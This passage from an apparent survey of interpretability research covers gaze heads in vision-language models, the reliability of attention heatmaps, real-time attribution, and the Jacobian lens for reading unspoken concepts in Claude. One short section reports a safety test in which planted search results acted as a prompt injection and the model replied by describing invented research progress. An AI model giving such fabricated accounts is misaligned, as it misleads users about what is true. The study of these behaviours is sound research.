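They then asked the model to describe the whole strip, without a question about a particular panel. This time they measured attention weight multiplied by the length of the value, a correction that Kobayashi and colleagues introduced for text. The gaze heads' attention stayed on the first panel while the model described it, moved to the second within a few tokens of the description moving on, and continued this way to the sixth. When the prompt asked for the panels in reverse order, the heads' attention moved from the sixth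 panel to the first. A hundred other heads showed no such pattern.

The researchers could also change the model's reading order by editing its activations. They put a random letter on each panel and asked for the letter on a given panel, with and without an instruction to read the comic in reverse. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave them a "read in reverse" direction for each layer. They then added this direction during an ordinary question, one layer at a time. This switched the model's answer from the first panel to the last in layers 20 to 28 and had no effect in other layers. When they added the direction throughout a free description, 65% of the descriptions began with the last panel.

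The same method mostly failed for other orders. When Gandikota and Bau tried all 720 orderings of six panels, only the reverse order gave strong control, at 91.3%, compared with about 40% for the rest. But the model follows any order perfectly when the prompt states it. They concluded that something more flexible than a single direction must handle requests for particular panels, and the gaze heads were the obvious candidates.

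### Pointing the heads somewhere else

The staircase in the heatmap may appear because the gaze heads supply the information the model describes. The same pattern would appear if something else determined the model's words and the heads attended to the matching panel afterwards.

Gandikota and Bau changed the attention scores of the gaze heads before the softmax, raising the scores for one panel's patches and lowering them for the other panels. They left the image, the prompt and all the other heads unchanged. A second AI model then judged which of the six panels the answer described, over 3,000 combinations of strip and target panel. The answers matched the target 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In one strip about a cat, the same question produced "Cat explores underwater" or "Cat explores space" depending on which panel's scores were raised. Making the same change to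 all 1,152 heads turned the output into gibberish.

They also tried two earlier ways of choosing heads for a map, and the choice mattered a great deal.

| How the researchers chose the heads | Answer matches target, 10 heads | Answer matches target, 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze score | 45.3% | 83.1% |
| Unusually high attention to the image as a whole | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Attention concentrated in one area of the image | 24.3% | 60.2% |
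| Random other heads | 9.8% | 14.6% |

The three methods' top-ten lists had almost no attention heads in common, so the heads in one published map may have much less to do with the answer than the heads in another.

In another experiment, the researchers moved the target every 50 tokens while the model was writing. The model described the panels in an order that closely followed their schedule (a correlation of 0.87), but it still numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3 as if it were reading from left to right. A reader relying on those numbers would have misidentified the panels.

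The gaze heads also worked on photographs. When the researchers pointed them at one object, the model named that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads, though small objects were harder. Not every model has such heads. Several other models reached peak accuracies between 60% and 73%, but two LLaVA models reached 39.0% and 35.3%, and Bunny-3B only 8.3%. The weak models all had vision encoders that their developers kept fixed while training the rest. Gandikota and Bau suggest this as a possible cause but have not tested it.

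### Looking comes after choosing

A gaze-head map shows where the model is reading, but not necessarily where or when it chose what to read. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) followed up in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* by showing a model strips of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asking questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another, choosing the pairs so that each kind of information the copy might carry would lead to a different answer.

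Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 match the star to its panel while the model is still processing the word "star" in the question. Other heads then carry the location to the position where the answer will appear, and the gaze heads fetch the letter only after that. In 83.6% of lists of objects in photographs, the gaze heads at a comma already favoured the object the model would name next over the one it had just named.

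This time the researchers chose gaze heads by their effect on the answer rather than by their attention patterns. Redirecting these 32 heads made the model read the letter in the new panel 74.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the 100 heads from the earlier study. Part of the difference may come from the task, since reading letters is narrower than describing comics.

When Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked these 32 heads from the image, 88.2% of the answers stayed correct. Tokens between the word "star" and the answer had also copied the letter from the image, and the model used that copy. With both routes blocked, only 2.6% of the answers stayed correct. So even a map made from heads with a proven effect can leave out a second route that is enough by itself to produce the answer.

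### Attention one token at a time

Gupta and colleagues asked *when* a model uses the image. Their main test pairs a picture of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle in text, and the model must name the fruit and then solve the puzzle in a fixed wording. They ran it on two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, both open model families. For every generated token, they added up the attention to the image, the puzzle, the instructions and the model's own earlier words.

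In some of the models, the first token of the input, a formatting marker, received about 30% of the attention at every step. It is an attention sink like those in text models, and blocking attention to it did no harm. Subtracting each part's average attention over all steps removed this background and left clear peaks. Attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the numerical answer. Attention to the instructions rose when the model switched tasks. When the instructions put the puzzle first, the image and puzzle peaks swapped order.

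The researchers then blocked attention to the image at chosen moments. A narrow block stopped only the current token from attending to the image. A full block also stopped the tokens between the image and the current token, which could otherwise pass on information from it. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly (B stands for billions of parameters).

| Block | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
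|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Narrow, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Full, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Full, during "The fruit in the image is" | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

The image mattered when the model was about to name the fruit and hardly at all a few words earlier, as expected from the peaks. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because LLaVA-OneVision 7B guessed common fruits such as "apple" or "banana" and the Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves after the block ended. The smallest model borrowed nouns from the maths puzzle, giving answers such as "the fruit in the image is money", and other answers said there was no fruit.

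Raising attention at the right moment also helped. In a task where a caption contradicts the picture, LLaVA-OneVision 7B attended mostly to the caption even while describing the picture, and got both the picture and the caption right only 21.3% of the time. Boosting attention to the picture and then to the caption, each at the word that depended on it, raised this to 49.8%. Boosting attention to the picture throughout lowered it to 8.6%.

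These experiments treat the image as one block, so they show when the model needs the image but not whether it needs the brightest patches. Gupta and colleagues also found that labelling maps by word can mislead. Attention to the image is high in the forward pass that produces "strawberry" and again in the next one, which takes "strawberry" as its input. Part of the attention therefore relates to words the model has already written.

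### Does a sharp map mean a right answer?

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, found that how tightly a model's attention focused on an image had a correlation indistinguishable from zero with whether its answer was correct. People often trust an answer more when the map behind it has one tight bright spot. The study covered LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with a correct answer was −0.012 for how widely the attention spread over the image and 0.001 for the number of separate bright areas beyond the first.

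A classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using eleven features of the attention, with the correct labels available, reached 52% to 55% accuracy, close to guessing. A classifier that used attention from all 32 layers did better. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rate the right one higher about 72% of the time. The attention therefore contains some information about correctness, but in a form nobody could see in a heatmap.

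The models used the regions they attended to. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. In one case, PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight cluster when it was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, and it wrongly answered no.

Mann and colleagues measured sharpness, but a sharp map can highlight the wrong place. Other researchers have compared maps with regions that people marked as relevant. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the deeper layers of several model families gave more attention to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting those areas in the image and asking again improved accuracy. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared attention to the target region with attention to background areas of the same size, and the curves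 for right and wrong answers overlapped. On the visual puzzles of *Mind's Eye* (2026), accuracy was higher when the correct option received more attention, but it stayed well below human performance even on the quarter of items with the most such attention.

One result points more strongly the other way. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) counted strong attention links between pairs of image patches. Links involving the relevant region made up 13.1% of the total for right answers and 4.2% for wrong ones. These links measure how patches exchange information, while the other studies measured what the answer draws from the patches, so the findings can all be true. Finding the right part of the image seems to be necessary for many questions, but the model can still misinterpret what it finds. A map of the answer's attention is better evidence of where information came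 from than of whether the answer is right.

### Attribution while the model reasons

Newer models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning about an image before answering, and a user may want to see what each step relies on as it appears. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, built a display for this called vStream. The quantity they want is the effect of blocking a region $k$ of the image on the probability of a step $S$ of the reasoning:

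$$\Delta_k(S) = \log p(S \mid \text{image}) - \log p(S \mid \text{image with } k \text{ blocked})$$

If blocking a chart's legend cuts the probability of a step from 0.5 to 0.05, the effect is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Computing this directly means rerunning the model for every region at every step, and a typical image has between 16 and 128 regions.

vStream estimates it from attention weights that the model has computed anyway. For each region, it takes the average weight that each head gave to the region during the step, multiplies each average by a number specific to that head, and adds up the results. Kang and colleagues learned these numbers beforehand by blocking random sets of regions in 2,000 examples and measuring the true effects, which took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

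The researchers checked the estimates against the effects of real blocking on four reasoning models. On one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.72. The best of the slow methods scored 0.71 and took about a hundred times as long. Attention averaged over all heads scored 0.40, not far above the 0.31 for random scores. The attention weights did contain the information, but the researchers could extract it only after measuring which heads mattered.

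The display has limits that its users cannot see. The estimates explained 65% of the variation in the true effects. A separate vision model divides the image into regions and decides how to shade the patches within each one, so the fine detail comes from that model rather than the one being explained. The true effects are measured with the earlier reasoning text held fixed, so a region can score low at a late step because the model has already described it in words. Kang and colleagues found that, from about a fifth of the way through, the estimates fit worse in runs that ended in a wrong answer. They suggest using the poor fit as an early warning, but it also means that the display is less accurate in the runs that most need checking.

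### Changing a picture while the model makes it

In a model that generates video from text, patches of the video draw on words of the prompt through *cross-attention*. A map for the word "tulip" shows which patches drew on that word. If the map covers the flower, the word may have shaped the flower, or the patches may already have looked like a tulip and so matched the word. Many such models start from random noise and refine the picture in steps, so both can be true at different stages.

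Changing the attention while keeping the prompt and settings fixed helps to separate what a heatmap shows from what the attention does. Cole and Grierson's *Real-Time AttentionBender* describes a tool that lets artists do this live, at about 15 frames per second. In one example, the prompt is "a purple tulip flower", and turning down the attention to "purple tulip" changes the flower's colour but leaves the composition intact. Someone who saw only the original map would have to assume that those words controlled the colour, but the artist can test it. The tool also shows live attention maps, so the artist can watch the maps and the image together.

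Editing a map can also show that it means less than it seems to. In *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson (2026) used an earlier version of the tool, which did not run live, to rotate, shift and resize cross-attention maps, and looked at more than 4,500 generated videos. If a map were a plan of where each thing goes, shifting it should shift the thing, but the changes often spread distortions through the whole picture instead. Cole and Grierson explored this as artists and judged the results by eye. They have yet to run formal measurements or user studies.

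An edit that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Fast video models store information from earlier frames to save time, and Cole and Grierson found that this stored information can weaken or override a change made partway through. An artist could turn a control, see the same flower and wrongly conclude that the attention had no effect. The tool therefore has a button that clears the stored information.

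## Can a model think about one thing while its output is about another?

Posner and colleagues showed that people can attend to one place while looking at another, by changing a cue while participants kept their eyes still. Researchers can test a language model in the same way, by keeping its output the same, changing what they ask it to think about, and looking for a difference inside the model. Attention heatmaps are of limited use for this, because they show which positions a head drew on but not what information it took from them.

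Most of these experiments read the content with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's soccer and rugby experiment.

### How the J-lens works

The J-lens improves on an older tool, the *logit lens*. The logit lens takes a transformer's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network, but earlier layers represent information differently, so their results are often gibberish.

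The J-lens first translates the early activation into the form that the last step expects. Suppose someone changes one number in an activation by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the numbers in the final activation, both at the same position and at every later one. A grid called the Jacobian records how much each final number shifts for each number changed. Gurnee and colleagues average these grids over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each:

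$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $h_{L,t'}$ is the final activation at the same or a later position $t'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. In a model with 4,096 numbers per position, $J_\ell$ is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, and each layer has its own. To read an activation, software multiplies it by the grid and then applies the model's usual last step:

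$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

This gives every token a score. The readout is the highest-scoring tokens, which are those that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to write now or later. Without $J_\ell$, the formula is the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different texts. In the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the model's internal pattern for "spider" makes "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from this text alone would link the pattern to "8". Few other texts ask how many legs a spider has, so after averaging over a thousand texts, the remaining effect is to make the word "spider" more likely. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations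 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists whose theory of conscious access in the brain inspired many of the experiments.

The J-lens also differs from tools that learn to predict a model's output from its early layers. One of these, the tuned lens, tends to skip to the answer. On a question whose answer was "red", it showed "red" from a little over a third of the way through the network, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in later and later layers. Nanda (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's team studying the insides of language models, explains in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that a prediction picks up whatever the later layers are likely to compute, whereas the tiny nudge used by the J-lens is too small to set off that processing.

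*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, and by layer 29 it showed "eight" instead.

The informative J-lens readouts come from the middle layers of a network. In the first third of the network they are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they only show the next word.

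Each word in the vocabulary has a direction in activation space, called its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more words than an activation has numbers, so a mixture of enough of these vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the activations that a mixture of only a few vectors can produce, usually 25 at most. The mixture of a few vectors that best matches an activation is its J-space part, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

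Several words can describe one idea, so 25 words can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Claude read a list of 80 unrelated words, the J-lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and one or two in any single layer. When colour words came after eight animals, the first colour displaced most of the animals. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas, which change abruptly with the topic. The J-space is therefore a reasonable place to look for attention in the functional sense.

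### Copying a sentence with something else in mind

In the central experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They applied the J-lens partway through "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" also appeared, as did words that describe the task of concentrating, such as "thoughts" and "imagery". In the last few layers the readout changed to "edly", the rest of the word Claude was copying.

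They then asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same position, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". Neither result appeared in the prompt or in Claude's output. Both times, the output was only the sentence about a painting, copied correctly.

In another example, the prompt was "Count to five and introspect deeply". While Claude counted to five, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, along with "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness".

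The citrus result is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it looks. The concept almost never appeared in the J-lens when the prompt didn't mention it, but mentioning it without any instruction to think about it made it appear on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. This resembles priming, the psychological effect that Lindsay thought might be closest to self-attention.

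Telling Claude that a concept was irrelevant to the task kept it well below the level that a bare mention produced, though still above zero. But telling it "whatever you do, do not think about" the concept had hardly any effect. People asked not to think of a white bear have the same trouble. In a further test with 40 concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-lens on 93% of the trials that forbade the thought, and "damn" on 82%. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively read this as a sign that the model registers its own lapse, but they have not shown that the lapse causes these words to appear, and the instruction not to think about the concept could produce them by itself.

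Claude also seems limited in doing two things at once. When the researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying, the two often appeared at the same token, as chance would predict. With citrus fruits and 3² − 2, where one appeared, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. Adding the second task also reduced, from 95% to 72%, the share of trials in which the answer to 3² − 2 appeared anywhere.

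Holding a thought in mind did not change how Claude processed the text in front of it. When researchers showed it JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python, "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens. They also used a probe that distinguished Python from other code, with its J-space component removed. The probe responded strongly to real Python but only weakly to the imagined Python.

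### Unspoken content without an instruction

Claude can also hold something in mind without being asked to and leave it out of its output. During a safety test, an automated tester invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and it searched for recent research on the inner workings of AI models. The tester returned made-up results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its team in that field and released unsafe models. Claude's reply ignored the results and described invented research progress. Someone reading the reply might conclude that the model had overlooked them. But at a position within those results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that Claude suspected a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate a model. Nanda found this case impressive and wrote that the explanation would not have come to mind from the transcript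 alone.

In another test, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its reply, selecting the option it had rejected. Right after that opening, "BUT" in capitals was prominent in the J-lens, much more so than when they selected its preferred option or made it state a wrong fact. In 88% of cases Claude still went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in most of the rest it ended its reply. When the opening contained an obvious error, Claude nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

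These two cases are observations without interventions, so they show that the content was present but not that it affected the reply. Nanda also expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show some that the model is not using.

### Swapping the unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words the J-lens shows affect a model's answer by swapping one word for another. They measured how much of each word's J-lens vector was present in an activation and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in those layers changed the answer to "6".

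They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken step of the same kind. The swap gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" already contains some "8" and the vector for "ant" some "6", so that the swap changes the answer directly. Nanda found these experiments among the most convincing in the paper, but reported that in a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts.

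A swap also affected text that Claude had not yet written. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," it completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light," so the choice of rhyme also affected the word before it.

If the J-space holds a concept in a form that many processes can use, replacing that concept with another should change the answers to many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of those with number words. Doubling the strength of the swap raised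 the total to 101. *J-Space* treats this as good evidence that different processes reuse one representation, but not that the representation fully controls the answer. In most of the failures, the original word was only faintly present in the J-lens. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words.

The researchers also tested whether other representations of a concept would work as well as the J-space. They built a second representation of each unspoken concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied the concept in different ways, and split it into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's effect seems to have come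 mostly from later layers copying the new concept into the J-space, because the success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) deleted concepts instead of swapping them, in three open models. Two of these, Ouro and Huginn, run the same layers in a loop. Deleting the J-lens vector for the concept a question was about left 72% of previously correct answers still correct in Qwen, 71% in Ouro and 61% in Huginn. Deleting the vector for an unrelated word changed no answers. The models depend on the J-space more than these percentages suggest, since a later pass through the loop can rebuild a single deleted vector.

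### Fluent text without the J-space

The earlier swap of "Spanish" for "French" shows a limit of this method. It changed what Claude said about a passage but not the language in which Claude continued it. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap with eight passages and added a task that asked Claude whether the passage switched language partway through. With a French sentence inserted, Claude still answered "Yes" after the swap. "Spanish" was about equally common in the J-lens in every task, including those in which swapping it had no effect. A word's presence in the readout therefore doesn't show that the model is using that word for its current task.

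Some information doesn't appear in the J-lens until a task requires it. When Claude continues a passage with short lines, it has to track their length to know where to break them. The researchers gave it such passages with three different instructions, and each time swapped any number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties.

| What Claude had to do | Numbers in the J-lens | Effect of the swap |
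|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break stayed in the same place |
| State the line's length | At 20 positions | "65" instead of "46" |
| Give the first letter of that length | At more positions still | "S" instead of "F" |

The third task produced the most numbers, although Claude wrote none. Results were similar across 11 passages. Dehaene and colleagues compare the difference to the one in humans between routine processing, which runs without awareness, and flexible processing, which requires it.

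Without its J-space, Claude stayed fluent but could hardly reason in several steps. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to write, so that the removal would affect its unspoken processing and not just stop it from naming things. On ordinary text, the predicted next word usually stayed the same. In tests on 14 tasks, judging sentiment or grammar and finding an answer in a passage hardly suffered even with the widest removal, but performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

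Where predictions on ordinary text did change, Claude usually still wrote something plausible but more generic. For example, it no longer used the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. A reader could easily miss such a change because the text stays grammatical and on topic. Fluency is therefore poor evidence that a model has worked out the less obvious facts about its subject.

Whether a task needs the J-space doesn't depend in any obvious way on how hard the task is. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will need it, and that one could simply define "automatic" as whatever survives its removal. *J-Space* adds that the separation is imperfect, since stronger removals can also damage coherence.

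A model can also make decisions outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped parts of activations in a task where the model had to accept or reject something. Swapping only the J-space part left the acceptance rate at 0.45 to 0.467, whether the researchers counted 5 word vectors as the J-space or 200. Swapping only the remainder cut the rate to zero, as did swapping everything. At the decisive position, the J-lens showed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". Changing these words did not affect the decision, although they look like a comment on it.

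### A lamp that is not there

Conversely, a model's output can assert something for which the model has little internal evidence. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests on the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. The experimenter showed it 39 photographs without a lamp and asked, "Is there a lamp in this image? Answer yes or no." It answered yes all 39 times. It also answered yes all 39 times when there was a lamp, so its answer didn't depend on whether the picture contained one.

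The experimenter then applied the J-lens at the roughly 576 positions that hold the image and checked how each object's name ranked among the 32,000 vocabulary tokens. A lower rank means a stronger signal.

| Object | Median rank |
|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 |
| The lamp, absent but named in the question | 111 |
| Absent and not named | 430 |

Naming the lamp made its signal stronger than that of other absent objects, possibly because attention carried the word from the question into the image positions. The signal was still much weaker than that of anything in the picture, but this difference hardly affected the answer. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" started rising around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20, following almost the same curve whether or not the object was there.

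The experimenter then changed the question to "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", using whichever object the photograph did contain, and asked it with the options in both orders. The model got 75 of 78 answers right, or 77 if "Dalmatian" counts as a dog. Its one clear mistake was to call a phone a car. So the model had the information and could use it when the question required a comparison. The post attributes the earlier wrong answers to a known bias in this family of models towards saying yes. A yes-or-no question may also be harder because it needs a cutoff below which a signal counts as absent, whereas a choice only requires picking the stronger of two signals.

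The signals in the image also influenced what the model wrote. After the experimenter swapped "dog" for "cat" at the positions of the prompt and the image, the model described a photograph of a Dalmatian as a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". The swap had to be stronger than an even exchange to work reliably, and swapping two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect.

The study covers one model and 13 kinds of object. Its result doesn't depend on the J-lens, because the logit lens also separated the objects in the picture from the absent ones. A user can find the problem without access to activations, by asking the same question about a photograph that does contain a lamp or by offering a choice between two objects. Either test is enough to show that this model's "yes" is not evidence of a lamp.

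## What do the speed and length of a model's output say about its effort?

Producing live output takes a standard language model a great deal of computation, and the model can do only so much at a time. But it doesn't follow that the model has little capacity left for anything else while it is talking or typing, or that it has reached something hard when its output slows down. People tend to assume both about AI systems, and both are often true of people. Someone giving a speech in a foreign language will struggle to do sums at the same time, and will slow down at a difficult sentence.

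### What one token costs

A transformer with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards) uses nearly all of them once for each new token. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 16 billion operations, whether the model is completing "peanut butter and" with "jelly" or producing the first digit of 347 × 682. Many large models send each token through only a few of a larger set of sub-networks, but usually the same number for every token, so the amount of computation still hardly varies.

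A graphics processor used to run such models can do about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so the arithmetic takes about 16 microseconds per token. Fetching the parameters from memory takes much longer. At two bytes each, they fill 16 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of them for every token, which takes 5 milliseconds at 3.2 terabytes per second.

The processor also reads the stored keys and values of all the earlier positions. If each of 32 layers stores 4,096 numbers for the key and 4,096 for the value, one position takes up about 0.52 megabytes. Servers usually handle several users' texts together, which is called *batching*, because one reading of the parameters then serves everyone in the batch. With $B$ users in the batch and $n$ earlier tokens in each text, the time per token is roughly

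$$t \approx \frac{16\ \text{GB} + B \cdot n \cdot 0.52\ \text{MB}}{3.2\ \text{TB/s}}$$

| Situation | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| One user, 1,000 earlier tokens | 5.2 ms | 194 |
| 32 users, 1,000 earlier tokens each | 10.2 ms | 98 |
| One user, 100,000 earlier tokens | 21.4 ms | 47 |

Real systems are more complicated than the formula. Many models store fewer keys and values, for example, and large ones run on several processors at once. But the same sentence can take four times as long to appear late in a long conversation as at the start, and the formula doesn't depend on what the next word is.

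The pause before the first word has other causes. The model has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything, which takes at least 0.16 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt at the speed above. The prompt may include long developer instructions that the user never sees. On a busy server, the request also waits in a queue, so a long pause before an easy answer may only reflect heavy use of the service.

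### What measured response times show

Measurements match this arithmetic. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) timed a system that looks up documents and answers engineers' questions from them. Response time rose linearly with the number of output tokens and had no significant correlation with the number of input tokens. Step-by-step reasoning added about two seconds on average. Without it, a few short answers took far longer than expected for their length. A model does little computation for a short answer, so the extra time probably came from elsewhere in the system.

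*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) also found that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens, but that a longer context slowed the model down. The two results are compatible if the railway prompts were short, because a few thousand earlier tokens add little to the time per token. In the mechanics tests, turning on reasoning made some models take more than ten times as long to respond, and one model wrote 21 times as many tokens, but average performance improved only moderately.

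Total response time mostly measures how much the model wrote, including any reasoning that the user can't see. The number of tokens is a better guide than the time to whether a question was hard for the model.

### Does live output use up a model's capacity?

A model uses the same limited amount of computation for each token, however easy the token is to write. When the next word is obvious, the rest of the forward pass is available for other processing, and experiments on Claude show that the model can use it. Claude copied a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. It also kept writing fluently after researchers removed the J-space that its multi-step reasoning depends on, so fluent writing evidently doesn't need much of what that reasoning needs.

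The same experiments did find interference, but between two unspoken tasks. The answer to the sum appeared in Claude's activations less often when Claude also had to concentrate on citrus fruits. In people, this kind of competition often delays the response to the second of two overlapping tasks. A standard transformer can't slow down in this way, because each pass takes the same amount of computation. Competition can only change what the model computes, so timing it would not detect the interference.

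Live generation limits how much the model can compute between one token and the next. In the example above, the limit is 16 billion operations, arranged in 32 layers that run in a fixed order. If the next word needs a longer calculation than that, the model has to do part of the work at earlier tokens or guess.

During live generation, the software also does not normally remove a token once it has added it to the text, so a wrong word becomes part of the input to every later pass. The model can only add a correction afterwards, as the Qwen models sometimes did after naming the wrong fruit. Diffusion language models, a less common design, can revise words they have already produced.

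The moment a word appears is the latest the model could have chosen it, but not necessarily the earliest. When Claude completed a rhyming couplet, "fight" was present in its activations before it began writing the line that ended with that word.

### When speed does depend on the text

Some services use methods that make generation time no longer proportional to the number of tokens. The most common is *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one forward pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then generates the next token itself. Checking four tokens takes little longer than producing one because the processor reads the parameters only once in either case.

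Suppose the large model's pass takes 5 milliseconds and drafting four tokens takes 2, so that each round takes 7. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability $a$, the average number of tokens per round is

$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4$$

With $a$ at 0.9, a round yields 4.1 tokens, at 1.7 milliseconds each. With $a$ at 0.5, it yields 1.9 tokens, at 3.6 milliseconds each. Text that the small model can predict therefore appears about twice as fast. Speed now gives some information about how predictable the words are to the small model. A stock phrase in answer to a deep question would appear quickly, and a random string of letters would appear slowly even though it takes no thought.

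In *early exit*, the model stops at an intermediate layer if its prediction there is confident enough, so easy tokens take less time. Looped models could have a similar effect if they ran their layers more often for some tokens than for others. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design. With either method, the time per token would partly reflect how much processing the model did. But users can't tell from the screen which methods a service uses, and changes in server load can easily hide these differences in timing.

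### Voices, avatars and status messages

Many apparent signs of effort come from a component separate from the language model. In a common kind of voice assistant, the language model writes text and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud, setting the pitch, pace and pauses. A hesitation before a word reflects how the synthesiser learned to read sentences aloud, and another synthesiser reading the same text might not hesitate there. Some newer assistants use one network that generates sound directly, so the tone of voice is part of the model's output, just as the words are. Listeners usually can't tell which kind they are hearing.

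When an AI system has an animated face, separate software typically moves the lips to match the sound, and adds blinks and changes of gaze by its own rules or with another model. An avatar may glance upwards, as if thinking, because the designer chose that animation for the time before the reply arrives. A slow server would then make the avatar look more thoughtful. A person's gaze is a useful though imperfect sign of their attention because the same brain controls both, but an avatar's gaze is connected to the language model's processing only if a designer has built that connection.

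A status message such as "Thinking" usually means that the interface has sent a request and is waiting for a reply, and it could stay on the screen if the connection failed. "Searching the web" is better evidence of what the system is doing if an actual search triggers the message. A timer showing twelve seconds of thinking measures a real interval, but that interval can include time in a queue. Some providers hide the chain of thought and show a summary, which another model may have written. The pace of the typing can also be artificial, since an interface may collect tokens and release them at a steady rate, or hold back text until a filter has checked it.

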